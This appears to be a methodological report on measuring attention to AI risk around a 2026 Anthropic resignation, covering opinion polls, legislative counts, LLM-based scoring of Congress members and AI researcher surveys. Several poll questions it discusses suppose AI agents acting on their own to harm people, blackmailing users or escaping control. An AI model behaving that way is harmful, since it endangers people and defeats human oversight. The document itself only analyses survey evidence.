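People can be highly concerned about AI even when its salience is very low. Gallup asks an open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country, so people have to think of AI themselves. Between November 2025 and May 2026, 1% of people named advances in computers and technology in December and April, and the share rounded to zero in the other five months (Gallup, 2026). In May, 26% named the government or poor leadership and 15% named the cost of living. People could give more than one answer, so they could have added AI after naming something more pressing.

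Some concern about AI may be hidden in other categories. A father who says his daughter can't find work because of chatbots might be counted under "unemployment". The question also detects small changes poorly when few people name AI. In a sample of 1,000, a rise from 0.5% to 1% is only five more people, which could easily be chance. The share naming AI would have to reach about 2% before an analyst could be fairly confident that it had risen. All seven readings predate the Coxon resignation, so they can only serve as a baseline for the autumn waves.

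Polls from after the resignation show that other issues still dominated. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran topped Gallup's list of midterm election issues (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) gave the same order, with 50% of registered voters calling the economy "extremely important" and 50% saying so of healthcare. The economy also came first in a Pew survey (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). An AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

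When voters rate each issue separately, as in the figures Khatib gave, they can call ten issues extremely important, so AI could gain without any other issue losing. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll described by Lange (2026) in *Nine things on US voters’ minds ahead of midterm elections*, registered voters chose a single top issue, and 48% chose the cost of living, leaving 52% for everything else combined. A list also limits voters to the issues the pollster included. If a pollster added AI to its list in October 2026 because the subject was in the news, AI's score would rise from zero even if public opinion hadn't changed.

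The sharpest contrast between concern and priority comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the online magazine The Argument, fielded from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked it among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues.

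Those figures imply that about 2% of voters did both. So roughly 7% of people who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares imprecise, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have had little to do with treating it as a priority.

Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argued that the danger remains theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compared it to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. His argument is plausible, and if it is right, a resignation should raise the issue's salience less than an accident or a wave of layoffs would.

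Alternatively, many of the 27% may not firmly believe what they told the interviewer. In the YouGov poll that began on the same day, only 22% agreed with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, and 50% disagreed. Android Central (2025) presented an October 2025 poll as showing that most Americans expected AI to destroy humanity one day, yet 61% of the same sample thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Both beliefs could be true, for instance if people misused an AI less intelligent than humans. But respondents rating one statement after another may also just be agreeing with whatever sounds reasonable.

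### Extinction questions asked more than once

YouGov has the longest run of polls using the same question on extinction, which asks how concerned people are that AI might "cause the end of the human race". YouGov (2023) first asked it of 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, days after the pause letter, and asked it again that November. MarketingProfs reported the result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) published another in June 2025.

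| Field dates | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| June 2025 | not given | 43% |

The fall between April and November 2023 is about as large as sampling error can produce if the design effect was about 1.7. The further fall to 36% is too large to be chance. This looks like Downs's cycle, with concern high after the warnings of spring 2023 and then fading. But the series has no reading from before the pause letter, so concern may have been just as high in February 2023. By June 2025, concern was back to 43%. Concern can evidently swing by seven points within a few months, so a single high reading in September 2026 would not be enough to show that the resignation raised it.

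Earlier questions in a poll can also affect answers to an identically worded question. YouGov explained that the April 2023 question followed two others in the same short poll. One asked about a six-month pause and told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter warning of profound risks to humanity. People who had just read that may have been readier to say they were concerned about extinction than people answering a general survey a year later. If so, some of the later decline reflects the difference between the surveys rather than a change in opinion.

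The national figure can also hide opposite movements among political groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while it went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If liberals make up about 30% of adults, their 19-point rise adds about six points to the national total. A warning that simply frightened people should have moved both groups to some extent. A rise in only one suggests that politics played a part, perhaps because liberals associate AI with a president and companies they distrust. The three-year comparison can't show how much of the rise came before 8 September 2026.

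It is also unclear what people mean by "concerned". Someone who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-million chance may say they are very concerned because the outcome would be terrible, or not concerned because it almost certainly won't happen. In another survey, YouGov replaced "AI" with "a technology" in nearly the same question, and 41% were concerned. This is close to the usual figure for AI, so some answers to the AI question may reflect a general unease about technology.

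Other formats give much lower numbers. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 adults on 14 April 2023, eleven days after YouGov's first reading, partly to replicate it. Only 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. When asked which of five named threats was most likely to cause human extinction, 4% chose AI, fewer than chose any other. Depending on the question cited, a journalist could have accurately reported that nearly half of Americans feared extinction from AI that month, or that very few considered it the most likely cause.

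Quinnipiac University has the best pair of poll readings from before and after the Coxon resignation, though its question isn't about extinction. It asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" was 44% in April 2025 and 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). It was 53% in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September. Quinnipiac usually publishes within days of finishing its interviews, so the last reading was almost certainly taken after 8 September.

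All of the nine-point rise between April 2025 and September 2026 came before the resignation, but without the March reading it would have looked like an effect of the resignation. Much of the rise may have come from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% between April 2025 and March 2026. The lack of movement after March is moderately good evidence that the resignation did not make Americans much more pessimistic about AI in their own lives. It is weak evidence about fear of catastrophe, because people can expect AI to help them with their work for years and still worry that it will eventually escape control.

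Quinnipiac's September poll found 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The release gives no earlier result for this question. The 30-point gap between this 73% total and YouGov's 43% does not show that concern rose, because the questions and survey methods differ. Quinnipiac asked about a threat to human survival, which is a much weaker idea than the end of the human race, the subject of YouGov's question. Quinnipiac also interviews people by telephone, while YouGov's panel answers online.

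### Questions that pollsters ask only after an event

The survival question illustrates a common problem. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and other pollsters also published quickly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, ten days after the resignation, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Two days earlier, Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) had reported a poll on extinction and linked it to warnings from industry figures.

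The first poll on a question can't show that opinion has changed, but reporters often write as if it does. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity. The word "now" implies that most Americans were not terrified before, but the result might have been the same if Politico had asked in August.

When pollsters ask mostly during periods of high attention, the published record also exaggerates how worried people usually are. Suppose that 40% of the public is concerned in an ordinary month, and 50% in the month after an alarming event. Pollsters run one poll during six ordinary months and six polls in the month after the event. The seven published polls average 48.6%, but the public's average over the seven months is 41.4%. If an analyst uses the poll average as the baseline for the next event, a rise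 from 40% to 48% will look like no change.

Publication dates can also create false effects. Gallup published *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) on 15 September, a week after the resignation. The share of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete had risen seven points to 27%, but that was since the previous year, and the question was about jobs. An analyst could easily have mistaken the rise for a sign that the resignation had alarmed the public. Analysts should always record when the interviews took place, since some surveys are published weeks later. When an event occurs partway through a survey, comparing people interviewed just before it with those interviewed just after can give a much stronger test.

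### Polls commissioned by advocacy groups

Campaigners commission many of the polls on AI safety. They have an interest in the results and can affect them through the wording, the timing and the choice of what to publish. Demand Progress, an American campaign group, published the Bullfinch poll, which asked adults whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years and gave developing biological or nuclear weapons and blackmailing users as examples. Yes was the answer of 63%. Because the question named the dangers and asked only whether they were possible, the 37% who said no or were unsure are perhaps more surprising.

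Selective publication is harder to detect. If a group runs three equally good polls, each with a standard error of two points, and publishes only the one with the highest result, it will overstate concern by about 1.7 points on average. Companies and trade associations that oppose regulation can understate concern by publishing only the lowest result.

An advocacy poll can still provide good evidence of change if the group asks the same loaded question in the same way before and after an event, because most of the bias will affect both results equally. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Repeating its questions in the autumn of 2026 would have given a comparison at the same time of year, although a year's gap would leave many possible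 causes for any change.

Campaigners can also respond to accusations of loaded wording by testing several versions of a question. The AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates AI regulation, says it did so in a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety standards whatever alternative the question offered. The institute also published the full results, so sceptics can check the wording. A preference is more credible when it holds across several wordings than when it comes from a single question. But the poll measured policy support, and it took place three months before the resignation, so voters who already favoured safety standards in June can't be counted as people the resignation persuaded.

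## Tracking policymakers' words and acts

Polls measure what voters think, but a much smaller group of legislators and officials decides what governments do about AI. Legislatures publish their debates and date every bill, so an analyst can build a time series for almost any past period. The main difficulty is that politicians can easily talk about a danger, and most of this talk leads to no action.

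### Records that can be counted

Researchers usually start with floor speeches, committee hearings and bills, because legislatures publish them in searchable form. In many parliaments, members can also submit written questions that a minister has to answer, which gives a dated record of what each member asked. Letters to companies and agencies are harder to count because no central archive holds them. Executive documents include regulations and presidential orders. Social media posts are the fastest record but the least stable, because politicians can delete them. Aides also often write the posts.

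Transcripts of congressional hearings can take months or even years to appear. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers 32,697 hearing records from January 1997 to January 2024, but its team could not get any House Energy and Commerce Committee transcripts from 2021 and 2022, when Congress prioritised video during the pandemic. A count based on that committee's transcripts would have no baseline for spring 2023. Because of the delay, it would also probably show very little for autumn 2026, whatever the committee did.

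Sorting hearings by title can also misclassify them. In June 2025 a House committee held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", which sounds like a discussion of competition with China. According to an account quoted in thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the senior Democrat opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said that lawmakers' grasp of the subject that week would have been unthinkable months earlier, so interest in Congress was already rising more than a year before the Coxon resignation.

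A count of formal hearings would miss some of the attention policymakers give to AI safety. *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI* describes an informal meeting where experts and industry leaders briefed members of Congress. One of the experts, Robert Atkinson of a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill everyone but wanted serious federal funding for AI safety research.

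### The AI Index's counts

The best-known counts come from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. For *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, the consultancy McKinsey searched the Congressional Record, the published proceedings of both chambers, for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". Each event, such as a debate or the reading of a bill, counted once per search term, however many members used the term. In British and Canadian proceedings, each remark counted separately. The abbreviations "AI" and "ML" did not count.

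If 30 members mention artificial intelligence in one debate, the American count rises by one and the British count by at least 30. The American rule stops a single talkative member from dominating the series, but it also hides how many members took part. Ignoring the abbreviation "AI" avoids false matches but misses members who never use the full term. Using only the abbreviation has probably become more common as it has become familiar, so ignoring it is likely to understate growth.

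By the time of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), each legislative sitting in which AI came up counted as one mention. On this basis, mentions across 75 countries and territories rose by 21%, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. Once AI comes up at nearly every sitting, the count can hardly rise further, even if members become more alarmed. Spain supplied 314 of the 2024 mentions, or one in six, so a change in how one parliament publishes its debates could move the total.

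The 2025 edition of the AI Index counts 710 mentions of AI in Britain's legislative proceedings from 2016 to 2024. An earlier AI Index chart, reproduced in HolonIQ's *Number of Mentions of AI in Legislative Proceedings by Country, 2016–22 (Sum)* (2023), gives 1,092 for 2016 to 2022 alone. The newer total is probably lower because several remarks in one sitting now count as one. The 2025 edition nevertheless describes its latest change of method as slight, with minor effects on earlier totals.

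Counts of new laws have the same problem. Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* covered 25 countries, the 2025 edition covered 116 places, and the *AI Index Report 2026* uses a new tracker that covers only the G20, a group of large economies. The American total was 27 laws for 2016–2024 but 25 for 2016–2025. Russia was first tied for second place with 20 laws, then given as an example of a country that had passed very few. Figures from different editions therefore don't form a consistent series.

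The 2026 edition leaves out the series on mentions, so the figure for 2024 is the most recent. These are the latest counts from the two editions:

| AI Index series | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sittings that mentioned AI, 75 places | 1,557 | 1,889 | series dropped |
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress | 171 | 221 | not given |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 131 | not given | 102 |
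| US federal regulations mentioning AI | 25 | 59 | 58 |
| AI laws passed by US states | 49 | 131 | 150 |

The number of witnesses rose sevenfold in 2023, from 18 in 2022. The pause letter and the extinction statement could explain the rise, but so could ChatGPT, and yearly totals can't separate their effects any more than Pew's yearly polls can. Stanford HAI recorded the date of each hearing, so a monthly series is possible, though it would be noisy. The full dataset has 425 witness appearances at 107 hearings, or about four per hearing. That implies roughly 33 hearings in 2023, fewer than three a month, so chance alone would produce some months with none and others with five.

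A count of regulations needs to record whether each one creates or cancels safeguards, because both kinds add equally to the total. The total barely changed between 2024 and 2025, but in early 2025 the Trump administration revoked the Biden administration's order on safe AI and replaced it with one meant to remove barriers to AI development. All these series also measure attention to AI in general, so none of them can be used as a measure of attention to AI safety.

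### Scoring every member of Congress

Researchers can use language models to examine what each politician has said about the danger of AI, instead of counting how often a phrase appears. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a blog post from 16 January 2026, did this for the whole US Congress for about $300. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

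The author had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then gave each member three scores, for how seriously they took AGI, how worried they were about a risk to humanity, and how far they saw AI as a contest with China. On the China scale, 0 meant that China played no part in the member's views and 100 meant that China alone drove them. GPT-4o could assign probability to several scores for the same member, such as 30 and 90, so the author averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

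Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Roughly 20 members took AGI seriously, and the published list names 21: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent Bernie Sanders. The post describes seven of them, including six Republicans, as focused mainly on competition with China or otherwise not clearly concerned about safety. Taking advanced AI seriously is therefore a poor proxy for worrying about it, and a measure that mixed the two could rise after a Chinese breakthrough even if concern about safety hadn't changed.

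The author acknowledged that summarising beliefs is subjective, that politicians often change their minds, and that an AI system wrote much of the code. The author checked many of the quotes and found few errors, spot-checked the scores, and agreed with a reader that a separate verification pass would have helped. Another reader, who had recently started working in politics, pointed out that a member can voice concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

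This survey is a useful baseline for the Coxon resignation because it predates the resignation by almost eight months. But simply repeating it would give the wrong answer, because it counted statements of any age. One member, Dan Crenshaw, was listed because of a 2023 podcast. Since old statements stay on the web, a second search would find everything the first one found plus whatever members had said since, and the totals would rise even if members were speaking about AI less often.

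The repeat should instead compare dated statements from two windows of equal length, such as September to November in 2025 and in 2026. It should cover the same members, leaving out anyone who enters or leaves Congress between the windows. As with news articles, it should use the same models and instructions for both windows, and here it should also use the same search tool. Running the scorer twice on the same quotes would show how much its scores vary from run to run.

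The most reliable result would probably be the number of members who moved from silence to speech. Suppose 30 members spoke about AI risk only in the second window and 10 spoke about it only in the first. Members who spoke in both windows or neither tell the analyst nothing about change, so the test uses only the 40 who switched:

(30 − 10) / √(30 + 10) = 3.2

A value above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance. It would show that more members were speaking, but not that the resignation caused the increase.

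### Cheap and costly signals

A policymaker's acts are easier to interpret when an analyst ranks them by the effort and political risk each involves, including time, staff, and the possible loss of allies and donors. The timings below are rough and apply best to the US Congress.

| Signal | Who has to agree | Earliest likely response to an event |
|---|---|---|
| Post | The politician | Minutes |
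| Speech | The politician, with time on the floor | Days |
| Hearing | The committee's chair | Weeks |
| Bill | A sponsor and whoever drafts the text | Days to months |
| Vote that passes a law | Majorities in both chambers | Months to years |
| Money spent | Majorities, then an agency | A year or more |

The order isn't strict. A senator can introduce a two-page bill alone just to make a point, while a hearing takes a whole committee's time. Cosponsoring someone else's bill takes even less effort than introducing one.

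Policymakers' public statements change before laws do, because a statement doesn't need anyone else's agreement. Often only the statements change. A politician who posts about a famous warning gets publicity at once, while the public is still interested. Passing a law requires persuading colleagues who may not share the worry, and attention may have shifted by the time they vote. In 2024, members of Congress proposed 221 AI bills and passed four.

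A burst of posts and speeches is good evidence of attention but poor evidence of commitment. Senator Sanders was already on the January list, and promising a bill to pause AI development took him little effort. A committee chair who spent two days on hearings about AI risk for the first time would have given much stronger evidence of commitment.

Acts that take substantial money or political effort come so late that many other events could have caused them. The long lags that Peters and Hogwood found also suggest that a lack of such acts in the first few months is weak evidence that an event had no effect. By early December 2026, the Coxon resignation could be expected to have affected only the first few rows of the table.

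Government spending is the slowest signal and is hard to measure. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* put federal spending on unclassified AI contracts at $1.8 billion in the 2020 fiscal year. The 2026 edition, using a different method, found only $3.9 billion for the whole period from 2013 to 2024. The 2021 report also notes that suppliers may add AI terms to their applications, which inflates any count based on keywords. The 2026 edition's spending data end in 2024, so with the same lag, spending from 2026 would first appear in the 2028 edition.

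Most government spending on AI has little to do with safety. The US Department of Defense accounted for 74% of spending on AI contracts and similar agreements in 2024. The budget of a body that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would measure commitment to safety better than total AI spending.

### Calendars, elections and a few busy members

Congress normally returns from its August recess in the days after Labor Day. In 2026 Labor Day fell on 7 September, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic the next day. Speeches, hearings and bills on almost every subject increase when Congress returns, so a raw count of congressional mentions of AI would probably have risen even if Coxon had stayed.

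Dividing the number of events that mention AI by the total number of recorded events solves most of this problem. Suppose AI comes up in 2 of 20 recorded events in late August and in 30 of 300 in mid-September. The count has risen fifteenfold, but the share is 10% in both periods. Comparing September 2026 with September in earlier election years is a useful second check, because members behave differently just before an election.

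In October of an election year, members spend much of their time campaigning, so Congress has fewer speeches and hearings, while members' posts may increase. An analyst could mistake the fall for fading interest in AI, or the rise for a delayed response to the resignation. When an election changes control of a chamber, the new committee chairs choose different subjects for hearings. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, and sponsors often reintroduce them at the start of the next one, so some of the AI bills introduced in January 2027 will be old bills with new numbers.

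A few members can also account for most of a rise in total speeches. If the same five members make 80 of 100 speeches on AI risk before the event and 160 of 190 after it, the total nearly doubles, but everyone else's speeches rise only from 20 to 30. Reporting the number of different members who spoke helps readers see this, as does reporting the effective number of sources, the measure used above for news quotations.

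The date on a bill can mislead too, because its sponsor may have started drafting it a year earlier and waited for a good week to publish it. A resignation can then affect when a bill appears without affecting its contents. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on 3 August, summarises the federal AI bills that were active five weeks before the Coxon resignation. The resignation did not prompt any bill on that list, even if the bill's sponsors quoted Coxon in September.

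### Text reuse

Shared wording can link an official act to a particular event, which a count of mentions can't do. A minister who starts talking about AI risk in the month after an open letter could have many reasons besides the letter, but if the minister's speech repeats a distinctive sentence from it, the letter almost certainly reached whoever wrote the speech.

The clearest example is a speech by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. On 13 September 2023, fifteen weeks after the extinction statement was published, she read all 22 words of it to the European Parliament and attributed them to hundreds of AI developers, academics and experts (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She also called for a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel (ANSA, 2023).

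Neither ChatGPT nor a general change of mood could have supplied the exact sentence von der Leyen quoted, though either could have led her to worry about AI. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) says the language was also new for the Commission. Kayser-Bril, who works for AlgorithmWatch, a group concerned with the present harms of automated systems, reports that neither a 2016 US government document nor a 2021 Commission document listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. Two documents make a weak baseline, but the argument doesn't depend on them because von der Leyen quoted the sentence exactly.

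It is much harder to show that the statement changed what the Commission did. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, was already in final negotiations, and Mangin's *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative* gives 2 October as the date of the next round. Kayser-Bril says that von der Leyen praised American companies' voluntary rules seconds after quoting the statement, and pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months later. He suspects that company leaders had promoted talk of extinction to distract politicians from present harms. The sequence he describes doesn't establish that motive, but if his account of the AI Act is right, von der Leyen followed a striking speech with substantial action in the opposite direction.

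The UN General Assembly approved a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, so the panel von der Leyen proposed is a more plausible result of her speech. But the approval came two years later, and other people also wanted such a panel. Matching wording in the speech and the UN's resolution would strengthen the case for a connection.

To search for reuse systematically, an analyst splits the original text into overlapping runs of words and looks for each run in later official documents. A 22-word sentence, for example, contains 15 runs of eight words. The analyst then discards any run that also appears in documents from before the event, because stock phrases aren't evidence of reuse. A search for eight-word runs would have missed ANSA's report, which changed "mitigating" to "mitigate" and quoted only part of the sentence, so its longest match with the original is six words. A search for three-word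 runs would have found it, but along with thousands of coincidental matches.

Reuse of text between bills complicates the count. ACLU and CNTR (2026), a civil liberties group and a research centre at Brown University, found that AI proposals often contain language borrowed from other proposals and refined. Ten bills with the same clause may therefore reflect one decision and nine copies, so the earliest version should be compared with the event. If a clause in a bill from October 2026 closely follows Coxon's posts and appears in none of the bills on Steptoe's August list, the posts probably influenced it. If the clause was already in one of those bills, its wording came from somewhere else. The resignation could also have influenced a bill with no matching words, because legislators can express an idea in their own words.

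## Tracking expert attention

Von der Leyen presented the extinction statement to the European Parliament as the view of AI developers, academics and experts, so it matters how many experts hold that view and whether a public event can change it. Many experts knew the arguments about AI risk long before any open letter, so a letter or a resignation may reveal their opinions without changing them.

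### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reports the first wave, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) compares the 2023 wave with 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) reports a different team's 2019 survey of a similar group. The 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023 surveys all asked researchers to suppose that machines will one day outperform people at all or nearly all tasks, and to give probabilities for five long-run outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

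| Survey | People invited | Replies | Response rate | Median for "extremely bad" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% | 5% | not given |
| 2019 | Authors at the same two | 524 | 20% | 2% | not given |
| 2022 | Half the authors at the same two | 738 | 17% | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 9% |

ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all appeared between the 2022 and 2023 survey waves, but AI researchers' answers did not become more pessimistic. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed the same, the mean fell, and the share who gave it at least a 10% chance dropped from 48% to 38%. This suggests that the three events did not alarm researchers.

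AI Impacts also asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5% in both years, and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. Only 149 people answered this question in 2022, so the survey could have missed a real change of up to about four points.

In 2022, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, they gave the same chance by 2047. They expected powerful AI sooner but did not rate it as more dangerous than before, which looks more like a response to new AI systems than to warnings about them.

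These questions measure belief. The survey's closest measure of attention is a question about how much thought people have given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In 2023, 10.3% chose the highest answer, that it had been a particular interest. Grace and colleagues used the question mainly to check for bias, but comparing the answers between waves would be more relevant here than the extinction figures. However, the question covers all of a person's past thinking, so the answer can hardly fall when interest fades. Asking about the past month would work better.

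A long gap between surveys can easily mislead analysts about when opinion changed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025 journal version) reports that 49% of respondents in 2016 wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, compared with 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Without the 2022 survey, an analyst could have credited the two letters of 2023 with the full 21-point rise, even though 19 points of it came before either was published.

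### Other reasons for a change between waves

The fall in pessimism between 2022 and 2023 may be partly an artefact of who finished the survey. In 2022, 27% of participants dropped out before the end, compared with 5% in 2023, and only 559 of the 738 answered the question about outcomes. If the other 179 had all put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, the 2022 share putting it at 10% or higher would have been 36% instead of 48%, and the fall would disappear. That assumption is extreme, but a milder one could explain some of the fall. By the same reasoning, pessimism about extinction could have risen even though answers to the direct question about it stayed flat.

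The invitation list also expanded from authors at two conferences to authors at six venues. This probably mattered little, because in 2023 respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to everyone else. The effect of turnover is harder to rule out, because each wave of the survey goes to people who published recently, and many authors in a fast-growing field are newcomers.

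Zhang and colleagues could partly separate turnover among respondents from changes of mind because they contacted the 2016 respondents again and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. The date by which this group gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2062 to 2076. The new sample's date was 2060, close to the 2058 from the whole 2016 sample. The 14-year shift could be chance in so small a group, but individual forecasts can change even when the average stays stable.

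The new 2019 sample also answered questions about a less demanding milestone, machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker. People may find such machines less frightening than ones that are better at everything, which could partly explain the 2% median. Treating the four surveys as one series would suggest that worry more than halved by 2019 and then recovered.

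Small differences in wording can affect answers as much as asking about a different milestone. In 2023 AI Impacts asked a separate random group how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. The median was 10%, twice the median for AI advances in general. The two medians are logically inconsistent, since losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction.

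About 85% of the researchers invited in 2023 did not take part, and a common objection is that worried people are more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the results. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of such machines also gave a median of 5%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field.

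The mix of respondents could still change after an event. Suppose 40% of researchers are worried about AI risk, and 15% of both worried and unworried researchers reply to a survey. A resignation then makes the worried researchers keener to take part, so 20% of them reply to the next survey, while the response rate among the rest stays at 15%. Worried researchers would now make up 47% of respondents, up from 40%, even though no one's opinion had changed.

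### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 AI Impacts described the results of its 2024 wave as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) still used the 2023 wave as the benchmark for researchers' views. The series therefore can't yet show anything about the Coxon resignation. According to AI Impacts, a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was 53% larger than the 2023 wave but had a response rate of only 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues also chose their population differently, so their survey can't be used to extend the series.

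A monthly panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute is more promising. It follows AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with strong forecasting records. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026, reports that the panel expected AI to have a larger impact than it had expected the previous summer. Expert expectations were therefore already rising months before Coxon resigned. Expected impact isn't the same as worry. If the panel answered the same question about risk in both August and October 2026, its answers would be better evidence than any yearly survey.

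Familiarity with AI safety may determine how much an event can change someone's view. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject might make people worried, or people who are already worried might read more about it.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Each estimated the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment before and after Soares argued that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject before, 60% raised their estimates. None of the ten who rated their prior exposure as "expert level" raised theirs, and two lowered them.

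Ten people at a book talk are weak evidence about experts, and these ten may not have been AI researchers. Still, people who already know an argument may learn the least from hearing it again. If so, a famous warning should change expert opinion less than public opinion, unless it contains new information, as an insider's account of what happens within a company might.

### Counts of safety papers

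Researchers' choice of topics also shows what interests them. An analyst can count the AI safety papers published each month but, as with news articles, also needs their share of all AI papers, because the field has grown so fast. The 2016 survey went to 1,634 authors from two conferences. The 2022 response rate implies that half the authors from the same conferences numbered about 4,300, so the full list had grown roughly fivefold.

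The definition of a safety paper can change the count even more. In 2023 AI Impacts gave half its respondents an extra example of safety research, methods for reducing bias in AI models. This made no significant difference to how highly they thought society should prioritise safety research, but adding work on bias to a count of safety papers could greatly increase the total. Authors may also start describing their existing work on reliability as "safety" once the word attracts funding, as suppliers may do with "AI" in government contracts.

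Delay is the main problem in testing the effect of a single event. A researcher who becomes interested in safety has to find a question, do the work, write it up and get it through review. The delay varies among the studies in this section. Kestin and Soares dated their paper the same month as the talk. Grace and colleagues released their paper about three months after their October 2023 survey, and the journal version came out two years after the survey. Zhang and colleagues collected their last answers in March 2020 and posted their forecasting results in June 2022.

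Because these delays vary, a sudden change in interest produces a gradual change in the number of papers. Suppose researchers start 100 safety projects each month before an event and 150 each month afterwards, and that each project takes between 6 and 18 months to produce a paper, spread evenly over that range. The number of papers published each month would stay at 100 for six months, rise to about 125 after a year, and reach 150 only after 18 months.

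A brief burst of interest would barely show in monthly paper counts. If researchers started 100 extra projects in a single month and then returned to normal, about eight extra papers would appear each month for a year, which is less than the variation of about ten that chance alone produces in a monthly count of 100.

Conference calendars add to the delay. NeurIPS, one of the two conferences that AI Impacts has surveyed since 2016, usually takes submissions in May and meets in December. A jump in safety papers there in December 2026 would look like an effect of the Coxon resignation, although researchers would have submitted them months before it. An analyst should therefore date papers by submission, and even then should expect little change in the first three months. Paper counts are better for measuring whether interest in safety has grown over several years.

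### Signatures on open letters

Signatures on open letters arrive much faster than papers, but totals from different letters don't show a trend. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the pause letter gathered more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed the extinction statement, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The pause letter collected names from the general public and the extinction statement mainly from prominent people, so a chart of the totals would wrongly show support falling by about 99% in the spring of 2023.

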